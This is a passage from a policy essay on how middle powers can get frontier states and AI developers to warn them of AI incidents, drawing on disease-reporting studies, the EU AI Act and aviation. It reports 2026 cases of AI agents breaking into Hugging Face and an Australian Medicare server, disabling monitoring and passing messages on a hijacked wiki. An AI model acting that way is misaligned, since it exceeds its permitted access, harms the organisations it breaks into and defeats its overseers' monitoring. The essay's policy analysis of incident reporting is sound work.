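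Their theory also includes cases where disclosure does the state little harm, because the target lacks the means to adapt or already knows about the source, or because the source is about to come out anyway. They doubt that a state can solve the problem by removing the sensitive details, but they are mostly thinking of accusations, which need evidence to persuade anyone. A warning doesn't have to prove anyone's guilt, so Thai banks can block a malicious connection without knowing who spotted it, provided they trust the sender.

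### Lawsuits

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two weeks later, a group of state attorneys general sent it a letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). A subpoena followed on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and California sued the company on 16 November.

The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. California wants court orders to change how OpenAI works, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If each counted as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total about $400,000,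 a small sum for OpenAI. But a court could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of customers misled, and the orders and surrendered profits could cost far more than the fines.

The suit gives developers reasons both to disclose and to keep quiet. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, used OpenAI's own publications against it, citing its report of agents that disabled monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also lists foreign government databases of sensitive health information among the systems that OpenAI's agents attacked. This appears to refer to the Australian breach, in which OpenAI found no evidence that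 its model saw anyone's medical records. A company that reports an incident to a foreign agency may therefore see it described less favorably in a later domestic lawsuit.

But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of secrecy. He contrasts the 80 incidents with the 27 it made public, and says it stonewalled by handing over only public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found, and that it has been open about its efforts since July. No court has ruled on these allegations. If California wins on this point, every developer will risk more by staying silent. In the meantime, a lawyer reading the complaint would probably advise a client to tell outsiders as little as possible in writing.

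A non-frontier state can do only a little to reduce this cost. Australia can promise not to use a warning in its own prosecutions, but it can't make promises for California. The US federal government loses almost nothing if the company is sued, so it might agree to warnings that the company would resist.

### Trade and travel penalties

Governments have little experience of punishing a country that reported an AI incident, so the best evidence comes from disease outbreaks. China told the World Health Organization (WHO) about SARS on 11 February 2003, and later acknowledged that the outbreak began on 16 November 2002, 87 days earlier. The disease reached 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people and cost the world economy an estimated $30–100 billion, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*.

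Worsnop's *Provoking Barriers* (2017) explains why a government might delay reporting an outbreak. Other countries often respond with trade and travel barriers that do little to stop the disease. Nobody can hold them to an earlier promise of restraint once their own voters are frightened, so the country with the outbreak has a reason to conceal it. Worsnop's later study, *Concealing Disease*, tested this against data on how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and found that delays came from unwillingness to report as well as inability to detect the disease. Paying for better laboratories would therefore not be enough to prevent these delays.

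*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) uses reports of bacterial meningitis from 54 African countries to study what happened when the incentives to report changed. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began to require vaccination for pilgrims and focused on travellers from countries known to have the disease, so reporting an outbreak could now cause trouble for a country's own pilgrims. In 1996 the WHO reversed the incentive by setting up a group to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic.

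The study uses a regression on whether each country switched between reporting no cases and reporting some from one year to the next. Under the Saudi rules, an additional 5.0% of countries stopped reporting each year, or between two and three of the 54. Once vaccine was on offer, 6.2% more countries reported each year. Measles reporting, which neither policy should have affected, showed no similar break. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles as a control, the fall shrank to 3.4% and was only weakly significant, while the rise remained, at 6.6%. So the evidence that rewards increase reporting is stronger than the evidence that penalties reduce it.

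The countries that stopped reporting meningitis were mostly outside the "meningitis belt", where outbreaks had been small. Countries inside the belt kept reporting it, perhaps because nobody would have believed a claim to be free of the disease. Penalties seem to lead countries to conceal problems mainly when others might believe their denials.

Laxminarayan and colleagues warn that an observational study can't prove causation, and the WHO introduced a standard reporting method at the same time as the vaccine scheme. They argue that better procedures would have helped most inside the belt, whereas the increase was larger outside it. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Equatorial Guinea had reason to fear Saudi Arabia, but most of the countries that want warnings could impose few penalties that would worry the United States. A European Union ban would hurt the United States, though the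 developer would be hurt first.

### Loss of face

During the spy balloon incident of February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University as saying that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days or longer. An official who sends an embarrassing warning before then takes a personal risk and gets no credit for the damage it prevents abroad, for example in Jakarta.

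*The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) reports a survey of field epidemiologists, some of whom said that intermediate officials block reports on their way to the national level. The sample was small, apparently 56 people, since 35 respondents made up 62.5% of it. When asked what helps, 60.7% said that hearing back about outbreaks they had reported had a high impact, and 44.6% said the same of payments or rewards. A country that receives a warning can tell the sender's staff how it used the information, at almost no cost.

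Embarrassment also comes from abroad. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, covered the California suit within a day, including the 80 incidents and the 27. The article was quite sober, but the facts alone were embarrassing. Governments may even hide other countries' failures. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken a rule by showing how many countries break it and making the violations look more threatening. An official in Washington who wanted to preserve the new channel with Beijing might withhold news of a Chinese incident for much the same reason.

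### Who bears which cost

A protective notice, which gives only the signs to look for and the fix, avoids much of this.

| Cost | What the developer loses | What its government loses | Does a protective notice avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and weaknesses | Trade secrets, perhaps permission to sell | Its lead, and the safety of its own computers | Mostly, once the government has repaired its own systems |
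| Intelligence sources | Little | Intercepts, informants | Often, if the notice omits how the sender knows |
| Lawsuits | Profits, control over how it works | Almost nothing | Partly; a prosecutor can still subpoena the notice |
| Trade penalties | Customers | Exports | Mostly, if the notice omits the developer's name |
| Loss of face | Reputation | Standing abroad, and careers at home | Mostly, unless it leaks |

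### What silence can cost

A frontier state also takes a risk by saying nothing, because the victim of an AI-caused intrusion may conclude that a government ordered it. A week before the September summit between Trump and Xi, AsiaOne reported on proposals from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The experts feared that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network, leaving Washington or Beijing minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Melanie Sisson of Brookings pointed out that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or be compromised, and that the country under attack might struggle to tell whether this had happened. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University said one side's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side might mistake the response for an attack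 and retaliate.

Jiang proposed a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Freeman's account of the balloon incident gives good reason to doubt that anyone would answer in time. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

A misunderstanding with a non-frontier state would not start a nuclear war, but it could still do serious damage. If Australia's own analysts had found an intruder running commands on a Medicare server, they would probably have suspected a foreign intelligence service before an American AI company. A government with hostile neighbours might have wrongly blamed one of them. The explanation that a model did this by accident would also be much more believable before investigators traced the connection to California, because afterwards it would sound like an excuse.

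### A simple test

These gains and losses fit into one inequality. It is an illustration, meant for thinking through an offer, and no study has tested it. A state warns if

**b + h + q(E + L) > C**

- C is the cost of warning: everything in the table above, for whoever is deciding.
- b is the payment the state receives for warning.
- h is the help it receives in dealing with the incident.
- q is the discovery probability, the chance that others learn of the incident without being told.
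- E is what the state loses if the incident comes out anyway, including the danger that someone takes it for an attack.
- L is the added penalty for having hidden it.

If the state warns, it ends up with b + h − C. If it stays silent, it loses E + L with probability q, for an average of −q(E + L). Warning is better when the first amount is larger, and rearranging the terms gives the inequality.

This treats a warning as removing the whole of E, which is too generous for a confidential warning, because a journalist may still get the story and the state will then suffer some of E. A cautious official should count only L and perhaps part of E. The test also covers only a single incident, although states deal with one another for years. *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic* (He, 2023), a conference abstract, describes a signalling game about disease outbreaks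 in which a country is more willing to report truthfully when the game repeats indefinitely than when it happens once. So b should include the value of being believed next time.

The probability of discovery, q, varies widely between incidents and between countries. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, so q was effectively 1. Australia did not notice the Medicare breach for almost three months, so q was low, and OpenAI could probably have kept quiet. A free press and internet access are associated with faster outbreak reporting, and the United States also has plaintiffs and fifty state attorneys general who could uncover an incident. Incidents inside a Chinese developer are harder to discover, so Beijing may need a larger offer in return for the same warning.

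The inequality has to be worked out separately for the company and its government, and the answers can differ. In the Medicare breach, the federal government had little to lose from a quick warning, while OpenAI had to consider lawsuits. A payment to the federal government changes the result only if the government can make the company disclose what it knows.

A government can also avoid the question by not learning about incidents. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes that governments notify their own legislatures about certain offensive military uses of AI, and limits the loss of secrecy by requiring only the conclusion of an internal review, not the evidence. It acknowledges that an executive can escape this duty by never making the finding that triggers it. A promise to warn other states could have the same gap. An administration that never asks its developers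 about incidents abroad has nothing to disclose and can plead ignorance later, which lowers L. This is another reason to tie a warning to what the developer's staff know.

### Which terms an offer can change

| Offer | Terms it can change |
|---|---|
| Market access and regulatory recognition | b; also L, if the country can withdraw access from a developer that hid an incident |
| Legitimacy and membership in shared institutions | b and L; also C, if the institution can keep secrets |
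| Network data | h, if it shows the developer what its model did; q, if other countries can see the data too |
| Help with containment | h; also E, by limiting the damage |

Payment and help count only if they depend on the warning. The WHO's vaccine could change behaviour because it went to countries that reported an epidemic. If Japan helps to contain every American AI incident, whether or not Washington warned it, h is zero. Such help also makes E smaller, which gives Washington less reason to warn.

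Raising q is attractive because it doesn't require the frontier state's agreement. A country that monitors its own servers well makes it riskier for anyone who breaks into them to stay silent. But if its monitoring becomes good enough, it will find most incidents itself and will want warnings mainly to explain what happened.

### Fewer recipients or a narrower warning

The fourth way to satisfy the inequality is to shrink C, which depends on how many countries hear the warning and how much it contains. Part of the cost arises as soon as anyone outside the frontier state knows. The rest arises only if the warning reaches a rival, a prosecutor or the press, and each extra recipient is another place it can leak from. If each one leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the cost is roughly

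C = F + K × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

where F is the fixed part, K is the loss from a leak and n is the number of recipients. With p at 2%, one recipient gives a 2% chance of a leak, ten give 18%, and the 27 members of the European Union give 42%. The figure of 2% is invented, and real governments are not equally careful. Leaks are also not the only problem with numbers. A state that warns ten countries this time will have to explain to the eleventh why it was left out, and all of them will expect to hear next time.

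A narrower warning shrinks K and usually F. If the warning discloses only that a certain reporting interface executes instructions from strangers, a leak reveals no model, developer or source. The leak may still help attackers, so K stays high until a fix exists, then falls sharply. K stays high for years if the warning gives a full account of how a model escaped its developer's control.

An official should therefore ask for a fix on behalf of as many countries as she likes, but for a full account on behalf of her own country alone. Sharing the fix more widely may even help the sender, since the developer's model can break into fewer servers once administrators have repaired them, which leaves fewer victims to sue. She should be most careful with a request for both detail and many recipients, such as a detailed report to all members of a regional bloc, because each added detail does the sender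 more harm when more countries receive it.

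## Offering market access and regulatory recognition

A country that buys AI from American and Chinese companies can use its market to obtain warnings in two ways. It can let developers sell there only if they report incidents, and it can reward those that report, for instance by accepting a form they have already filed at home or by reducing their fines. In the inequality for when a state warns, the threat of losing the market raises L, the penalty for having hidden an incident, and the reward raises b, the gain from disclosing one.

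The threat of a fine for hiding an incident works only if someone might discover it. To take invented numbers, suppose a developer has worldwide sales of €40 billion a year and the law allows a fine of up to 3% of that, or €1.2 billion. If outsiders have a one in ten chance of discovering the incident, and the regulator would then impose a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine for keeping quiet is €12 million. The company also risks its reputation, but €12 million is not much compared with the possible cost of a lawsuit from California if it reports. A reward doesn't have this weakness, because the company receives it whenever it reports.

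### How a law on companies reaches a government

Market rules bind companies, while the official wants warnings from a state. For many incidents this difference doesn't matter. If the law requires an American developer to report incidents to the Australian government, Australia gets its warning even if the US government doesn't know about the incident.

A warning from the frontier government matters when that government knows something the company doesn't, perhaps from intercepted messages. It also matters when the incident involves armed forces, which don't need market access, or a developer that does no business in the country seeking the warning. In these cases, market rules can influence the frontier government only indirectly.

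If Europe threatens a developer with a ban, the company will complain to the White House, which can either tell it to comply or press Europe to back down. Given how the Trump administration has reacted to other countries' technology laws, it will probably press Europe.

Regulatory recognition, in which one country accepts another's tests, filings or approvals in place of its own, can give Washington its own reason to share warnings of AI incidents. Suppose Japan requires incident reports but accepts one filed with an American agency if the agency forwards it to Tokyo the same day. American companies then write one report instead of two, and the American agency sees each report first. If the agency stops forwarding reports, the companies have to file in Japan again, and they will complain to Washington rather than Tokyo.

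Japan currently has no US federal report to recognise, because the June executive order creates no duty to report incidents. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to report to state offices, which don't have to forward the reports abroad. Japan could still accept a copy of the California report from the developer. SB 53 already allows a similar substitution by letting California accept a federal reporting scheme in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict.

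### What the EU requires

As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of the most capable ones, which it calls models "with systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

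Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The firm adds that the Act defines many of these terms vaguely or not at all, which industry has complained about.

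The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets numerical deadlines for "without undue delay". ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the deadlines for disrupted infrastructure and serious harm, and the law firm BCLP gives the deadline for cybersecurity. The deadline for a death is in the Code itself.

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
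| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that its model was involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A similar arrangement, with a short notice first and a full account later, would have suited Australia.

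The Code is voluntary. A company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and one that doesn't must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. OpenAI has signed the whole Code.

The AI Office could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the three powers it now has as a sequence. The Office can first demand documents, then evaluate a model itself, and finally order a company to fix a problem and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company can also be fined for sending incomplete information.

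So the Commission now has the power to apply a version of "no warning, no sale", but few people to carry it out. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the responsible unit at 36 staff. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, in a statement printed with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit.

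The EU has postponed a separate duty for developers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, to report incidents to national authorities.

### Did anyone report an incident in 2026?

OpenAI told the AI Office about at least one incident, the Hugging Face attack. It is less clear whether the company told the Office about anything else, because journalists in Brussels published conflicting accounts.

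| Incident | Who found it | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Yes |
| OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki and passed messages on it, spring | Outside researchers | Disputed |
| OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, a registry of software packages, May | Outside researchers | None by 18 September |

The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported on the Commission's remarks of 7 September about the site, where the agents had written about 18,000 posts over two months. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that a report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that the company had not reported the wiki incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation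 into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) may explain the conflict. In its account, Regnier said only that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, which could have been the one about Hugging Face. Euractiv's version is probably right because it is later and more specific, but only the Commission and OpenAI know.

The RubyGems case is clearer because a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report. The researchers who found the incident said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. Euractiv's reporter suspected that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" narrowly.

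If the disputed wiki report doesn't exist, the EU's rules have produced one known report, about an attack that Hugging Face, the victim, had already discovered. Hugging Face had good reason to disclose the attack, so OpenAI revealed little by also reporting it to the EU. The rules have not yet brought to light an incident that would otherwise have stayed hidden, which is the kind officials in non-frontier states most need to hear about.

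The other difficulty is that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI had never released. The Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act doesn't clearly cover such a case. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and its reporting duty applies to models already on the market.

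There are three replies to this. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a small-business lobby, points out that another model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale in Europe. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but create no duties, mention incidents caused by a model's "development or use" (European Commission, *Recital 115*). And the exemption for testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. An evaluation that ends up inside another company's servers seems to fit that description, although the drafters had planned trials in mind. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

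If the Medicare portal had been in Lisbon, the five-day deadline would have run out on 17 August, because OpenAI had a record of the breach by 12 August. That is more than three weeks before the company wrote to anyone. But its lawyers could have argued that the model was internal-only and that a breach in which nobody saw a medical record was not serious. They might well have won on both points, leaving Portugal no better off than Australia.

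The Commission has not accepted this reading. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The AI Office has asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. If the investigation ends with a ruling that the EU's rules cover internal models, the rules will become a much more useful source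 of warnings.

Other countries might then benefit too. The AI Office has to keep what companies tell it confidential, but the Act allows it to share confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement with the EU. Signing one could be the easiest way for Australia or Chile to hear about incidents, since the EU would already be making companies report them.

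### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia plans AI-specific laws starting in 2027, and the breach has made them more likely to include mandatory reporting. *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes a possible duty on AI companies to disclose security breaches by their products. The duty would be modelled on new Australian laws that give firms 72 hours to disclose an intrusion.

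The existing duty to disclose an intrusion normally falls on the victim, which can report only what it notices, and Services Australia did not notice the intrusion. The proposed duty would fall on the company whose model broke in, so it would have applied from August, when OpenAI's staff understood what had happened.

Australia can also avoid the EU's trouble with unreleased models, because it hasn't written its law yet. The duty should depend on where the computer that was damaged or broken into is, whether or not the model is on sale. Australia could then enforce it against any developer with customers, staff or property in the country. It couldn't enforce the duty against a Chinese developer with no business there, though Australians could still download that developer's open models.

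OpenAI and Anthropic each plan a large data centre in Australia with a local partner. OpenAI and NextDC's 612-megawatt project in Sydney still needs approval from New South Wales. Anthropic's 2.16-gigawatt project in Queensland needs approval from the state and from the federal Foreign Investment Review Board. Economists expect the country's data-centre construction to be worth A$150 billion by 2030.

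Experts told Reuters that planning authorities may now give more weight to "social licence", meaning whether a company benefits the community it operates in. An approval could also carry a more specific condition, such as keeping a named contact at the national CERT and warning it of AI incidents within 72 hours. No Australian official has publicly proposed this. It has some advantages over a general law. The government would set the condition while the company wants approval, complying would cost very little compared with a large data centre, and Washington would find it awkward to object to the terms of a Queensland building permit.

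But a planning condition works best before construction. Once the data centre is running, closing it would hurt Australian workers and customers, so a threat to close it becomes less believable. State governments also control most of the approvals, and a premier hoping for construction jobs may not want to delay one over a reporting clause that mainly helps a federal agency.

### Who decides who gets Mythos?

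The EU's attempt to get access to Anthropic's Mythos models is a test of market leverage. It is only indirect evidence about warnings, because the EU wanted access for testing. Still, the Commission wanted something from an American developer, the developer was willing to give it, and the American government had its own views.

Anthropic offered the EU access in the spring of 2026 after talks. On 11 May the Commission was still negotiating with both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), which isn't a strong source. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, says that Anthropic had given roughly 200 organisations an early preview of Mythos. Some of them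 kept access, including Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security company, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it.

On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. He credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). The agency already had OpenAI's latest models.

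This sequence shows that Anthropic decided whom to offer the model to, that Washington could overrule it, and that the EU could do neither. The EU's market of some 450 million people did not prevent the cut-off, and a company's promise to a foreign government lasted only until Washington issued an order.

Brussels' new powers took effect on 2 August, between the cut-off and the announcement, so they could explain why it regained access to the model. But the dates would fit equally well if Washington had relaxed the order for its own reasons, or if Anthropic had wanted another set of testers. Regnier said nothing about fines. The UK's AI Security Institute got access to the preview with no AI law to enforce, which weakens the case for crediting the AI Act. The institute did have well-regarded technical staff who could tell Anthropic something useful about its model.

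Nor did ENISA get any right to hear about incidents, which testing a model does not reveal.

In light of the June order, a non-frontier state could ask the Commerce Department to confirm in writing that warnings of AI incidents don't need an export licence. American export controls can cover technical information about a product as well as the product itself, so a cautious lawyer might decide that a company needs a licence to send Canberra a full account of how a model escaped. The confirmation would require little of Washington, and it would prevent the next order from silencing companies that are willing to share warnings.

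### What recognition is worth

Recognising another country's incident reports saves a developer some paperwork. If thirty countries each wanted their own form within 72 hours, the company's lawyers would spend the first three days of a crisis filling them in, and the thirty accounts would probably contradict each other. A single form would be better for everybody. The EU already takes reports through one office instead of 27 national ones, and in a 2025 notice the European Commission said it wants its reporting to fit with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's common framework for AI incidents.

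But the saving is small compared with the cost of a lawsuit, and no company will admit to an embarrassing incident just to fill in fewer forms. Recognition of reports is still useful because companies that have already decided to report will do so sooner and more widely.

Recognising another country's test results could be worth much more, because local tests delay sales. Suppose local testing would delay a new model's release by three weeks, and the model would earn $50 million a week in that country. If the country accepts American test results instead, the developer starts earning that revenue three weeks sooner, and the country can ask for prompt warnings in return. Only a country that requires tests can make this offer, but a government shouldn't invent a pointless test in order to waive it.

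Because the American benchmarks are classified, regulators in Japan or the EU would be accepting a test result without seeing how the testers got it. This is safer for a country with its own testing institute, which can check a model occasionally.

Governments can also offer lighter penalties for early notice. Signatories to the Code of Practice recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but this does not reduce the fine. The Commission is investigating the Hugging Face attack even though OpenAI reported it, so another developer could fairly conclude that OpenAI gained nothing by reporting. Under European data protection law, by contrast, a regulator setting a fine must consider whether the company itself reported the violation.

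An AI law could set the discount in advance. For example, a developer that warns the national CERT within 72 hours, before anyone else has found the incident, might face at most a quarter of the usual fine. The country would probably not have collected the full fine anyway, because it might not have learned of the incident without the warning. It should keep the full penalty for recklessness and for incidents that somebody else discovers first. The company could still face penalties in California.

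### The aviation precedent

Aviation has combined recognition and warnings for decades. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a state must accept another state's airworthiness certificates if the issuing state's standards meet the international minimum. Few countries could check an airliner's design themselves, so they rely on another government's certification when they let foreign aircraft in.

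In return, the government that approved a design must tell others when something is wrong with it. Under Annex 8 to the Convention, a country that registers its first aircraft of a given type informs the state of design, which for a Boeing is the United States. From then on, the state of design must send that country any information it finds necessary to keep the type safe. The receiving country adopts any instructions it receives or makes its own assessment, and reports faults to the manufacturer.

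In aviation, countries don't have to bargain for each warning, and a poor country with two aircraft has the same right to warnings as a rich country with two hundred. The duty to warn falls on a government, and this works because that government already licenses the manufacturer and can order it to hand over what it knows. Market rules for AI fail to place such a duty on a government.

The Boeing 737 MAX tested this system severely. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive, which also went to other countries. The directive gave pilots instructions for responding if a faulty sensor caused the aircraft to push its nose down repeatedly, but left out the name of the software responsible, MCAS, which many pilots had never heard of. In December FAA staff estimated that,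 without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The public learned of that estimate a year later, at a congressional hearing.

A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft the next day. Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the EU followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it saw no basis for a grounding. The United States grounded the aircraft on 13 March, a few hours after Canada.

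The warning arrived quickly, and in that sense the duty to warn was met, but the message left out the facts that would have alarmed people most. The state of design, which had a national champion's sales at stake, was among the last to act. American officials handling an AI incident at OpenAI would be under similar pressure. Officials in other countries should value a warning but stay able to act without one, and on less evidence than Washington would want.

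The groundings also show that a country can withdraw recognition. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, European regulators insisted on reviewing the design themselves and did not clear it until January 2021. China waited until the end of that year. Boeing lost sales and the FAA lost standing, so both had good reason to avoid a repeat.

The comparison of AI with aviation fails in some places. A country knows which aircraft are on its register and can ground them. The model that entered the Medicare portal was not on any Australian list, and Australia would have had to ask OpenAI to take it out of service. A government can order a company to stop serving a hosted model to its citizens, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, which limits what Europe can threaten a Chinese developer with. No American agency certifies AI models, so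 for now Washington has no certificate for others to recognise. It also has no general power to make a developer explain itself.

### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy and middle powers, doubts that any of this leverage will last. His *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* criticizes the hope that foreign laws can change how American companies develop AI. He argues that using a consumer market to influence foreign companies works best the first time. Mid-level officials can settle the details of a new law before politicians notice, and companies then build compliance departments that make it hard to undo. The EU's data protection law succeeded this way. Each later attempt meets opposition earlier. AI is now a prominent political issue everywhere, and the American administration watches closely for foreigners regulating its technology companies.

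Leicht also thinks serious enforcement is unrealistic. Once a rule becomes burdensome, he expects the developer to get around it with help from the US administration and the developer's own economic weight. He expects European governments to be selective about which disputes they take on, because they have to fear retaliation. He isn't sure that the EU's transparency rules add much to SB 53, and he complains that middle powers are using scarce leverage to benefit the whole world when they should use it to benefit themselves.

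A second essay, Leicht's *Import Imperatives*, makes the threat look weaker still. Leicht argues that middle powers can't build the best models but need them, because attackers will have comparable ones. If he is right, a country that bans a model because it wasn't warned of an incident harms itself, and the developer knows this. He also sees a remote but real danger that the exporter will cut these countries off. ENISA's summer without access to Mythos was a small, temporary example.

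The evidence supports much of this. Washington has already called Australia's user safety proposals "censorship", and the country's under-16 social media ban and levies on platforms that carry news have also angered the Trump administration. The AI Office's unit is small, and public accounts of its work describe questions rather than fines. OpenAI apparently felt able to leave the RubyGems incident unreported.

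However, Leicht's argument is strongest against rules that change how a company builds its models, and a duty to warn changes much less. By his account, a developer calls the White House when a rule becomes "too annoying", but sending three sentences to a duty desk within 72 hours is a small burden. California and New York already require reports, so sending a copy to a foreign country would add little work. If a country asked for a full account of every unauthorised action by every model, Leicht's argument would probably hold.

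Leicht's complaint about altruism doesn't apply here either, because a warning about the Medicare portal protects Australians, whether or not it helps anyone else. He wants middle powers to concentrate on resilience against misuse, and a hospital that learns which server to patch is more resilient.

Publicity may either help or hurt AI rules. Leicht thinks they had a better chance when few people paid attention to them, which is plausible for a dull technical law. But the Medicare breach made Australian voters pay attention, and Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters that the government seems to have decided that public concern justifies acting even if the US objects. The company had broken into a government website, and a rule that follows an incident like that is easier to defend at home than one written to prevent harms nobody has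 seen.

The evidence doesn't show how Washington would respond to a real penalty, because nobody has yet withdrawn a leading American model from a large market over a failure to report an incident. Until someone tries, a cautious official should assume that the threat will get her short notices about her own country's computers and little else. She should rely more on rewards, which Washington has no reason to retaliate against, and use whatever leverage she has while the company is still waiting for its building permit.

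## Offering legitimacy and membership in shared institutions

Most countries' markets matter little to OpenAI or Alibaba, but any country can give or withhold its approval. Legitimacy here means other states' willingness to treat a frontier state's rules, institutions and technology as the proper ones to use. In the inequality for when a state warns, approval mainly adds to b, the reward for warning, though a shared institution can also change the penalty for hiding an incident and what a state loses by disclosing one.

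### What approval is worth

Some of the value of non-frontier states' support is commercial. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes technical standards, gives each member country one vote, so a small country's vote counts as much as that of the United States. If the organization's standard for testing AI agents followed Chinese practice, Chinese developers would already comply and American ones would have to adapt. A government that builds its public services on one country's models will also tend to stay with them because switching is expensive, and its neighbours may copy its choice.

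A frontier state also gains from a reputation as a safe supplier. The United States damaged its reputation in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution argued soon afterwards that the embargo had badly hurt the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. Prompt warnings would help repair that reputation, because buyers who hear quickly about faults have a reason to keep buying.

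China has given some idea of what it will offer in return for support. In July 2026 it founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Xi Jinping marked the founding by promising developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If Beijing divided these equally among the 38 countries that had signed up by August, each would get about 26 a year. Members probably hope for other benefits too, such as low-cost computing. Even so, 26 training places a year is a small enough return for joining that a country could reasonably also ask China to warn it when a Chinese model breaks into its servers.

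### The case for swing states

Countries undecided between the United States and China should have the most to offer, since neither power can count on their support. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls them "technological swing states", meaning countries with real technical and political capacity that can't impose rules on others.

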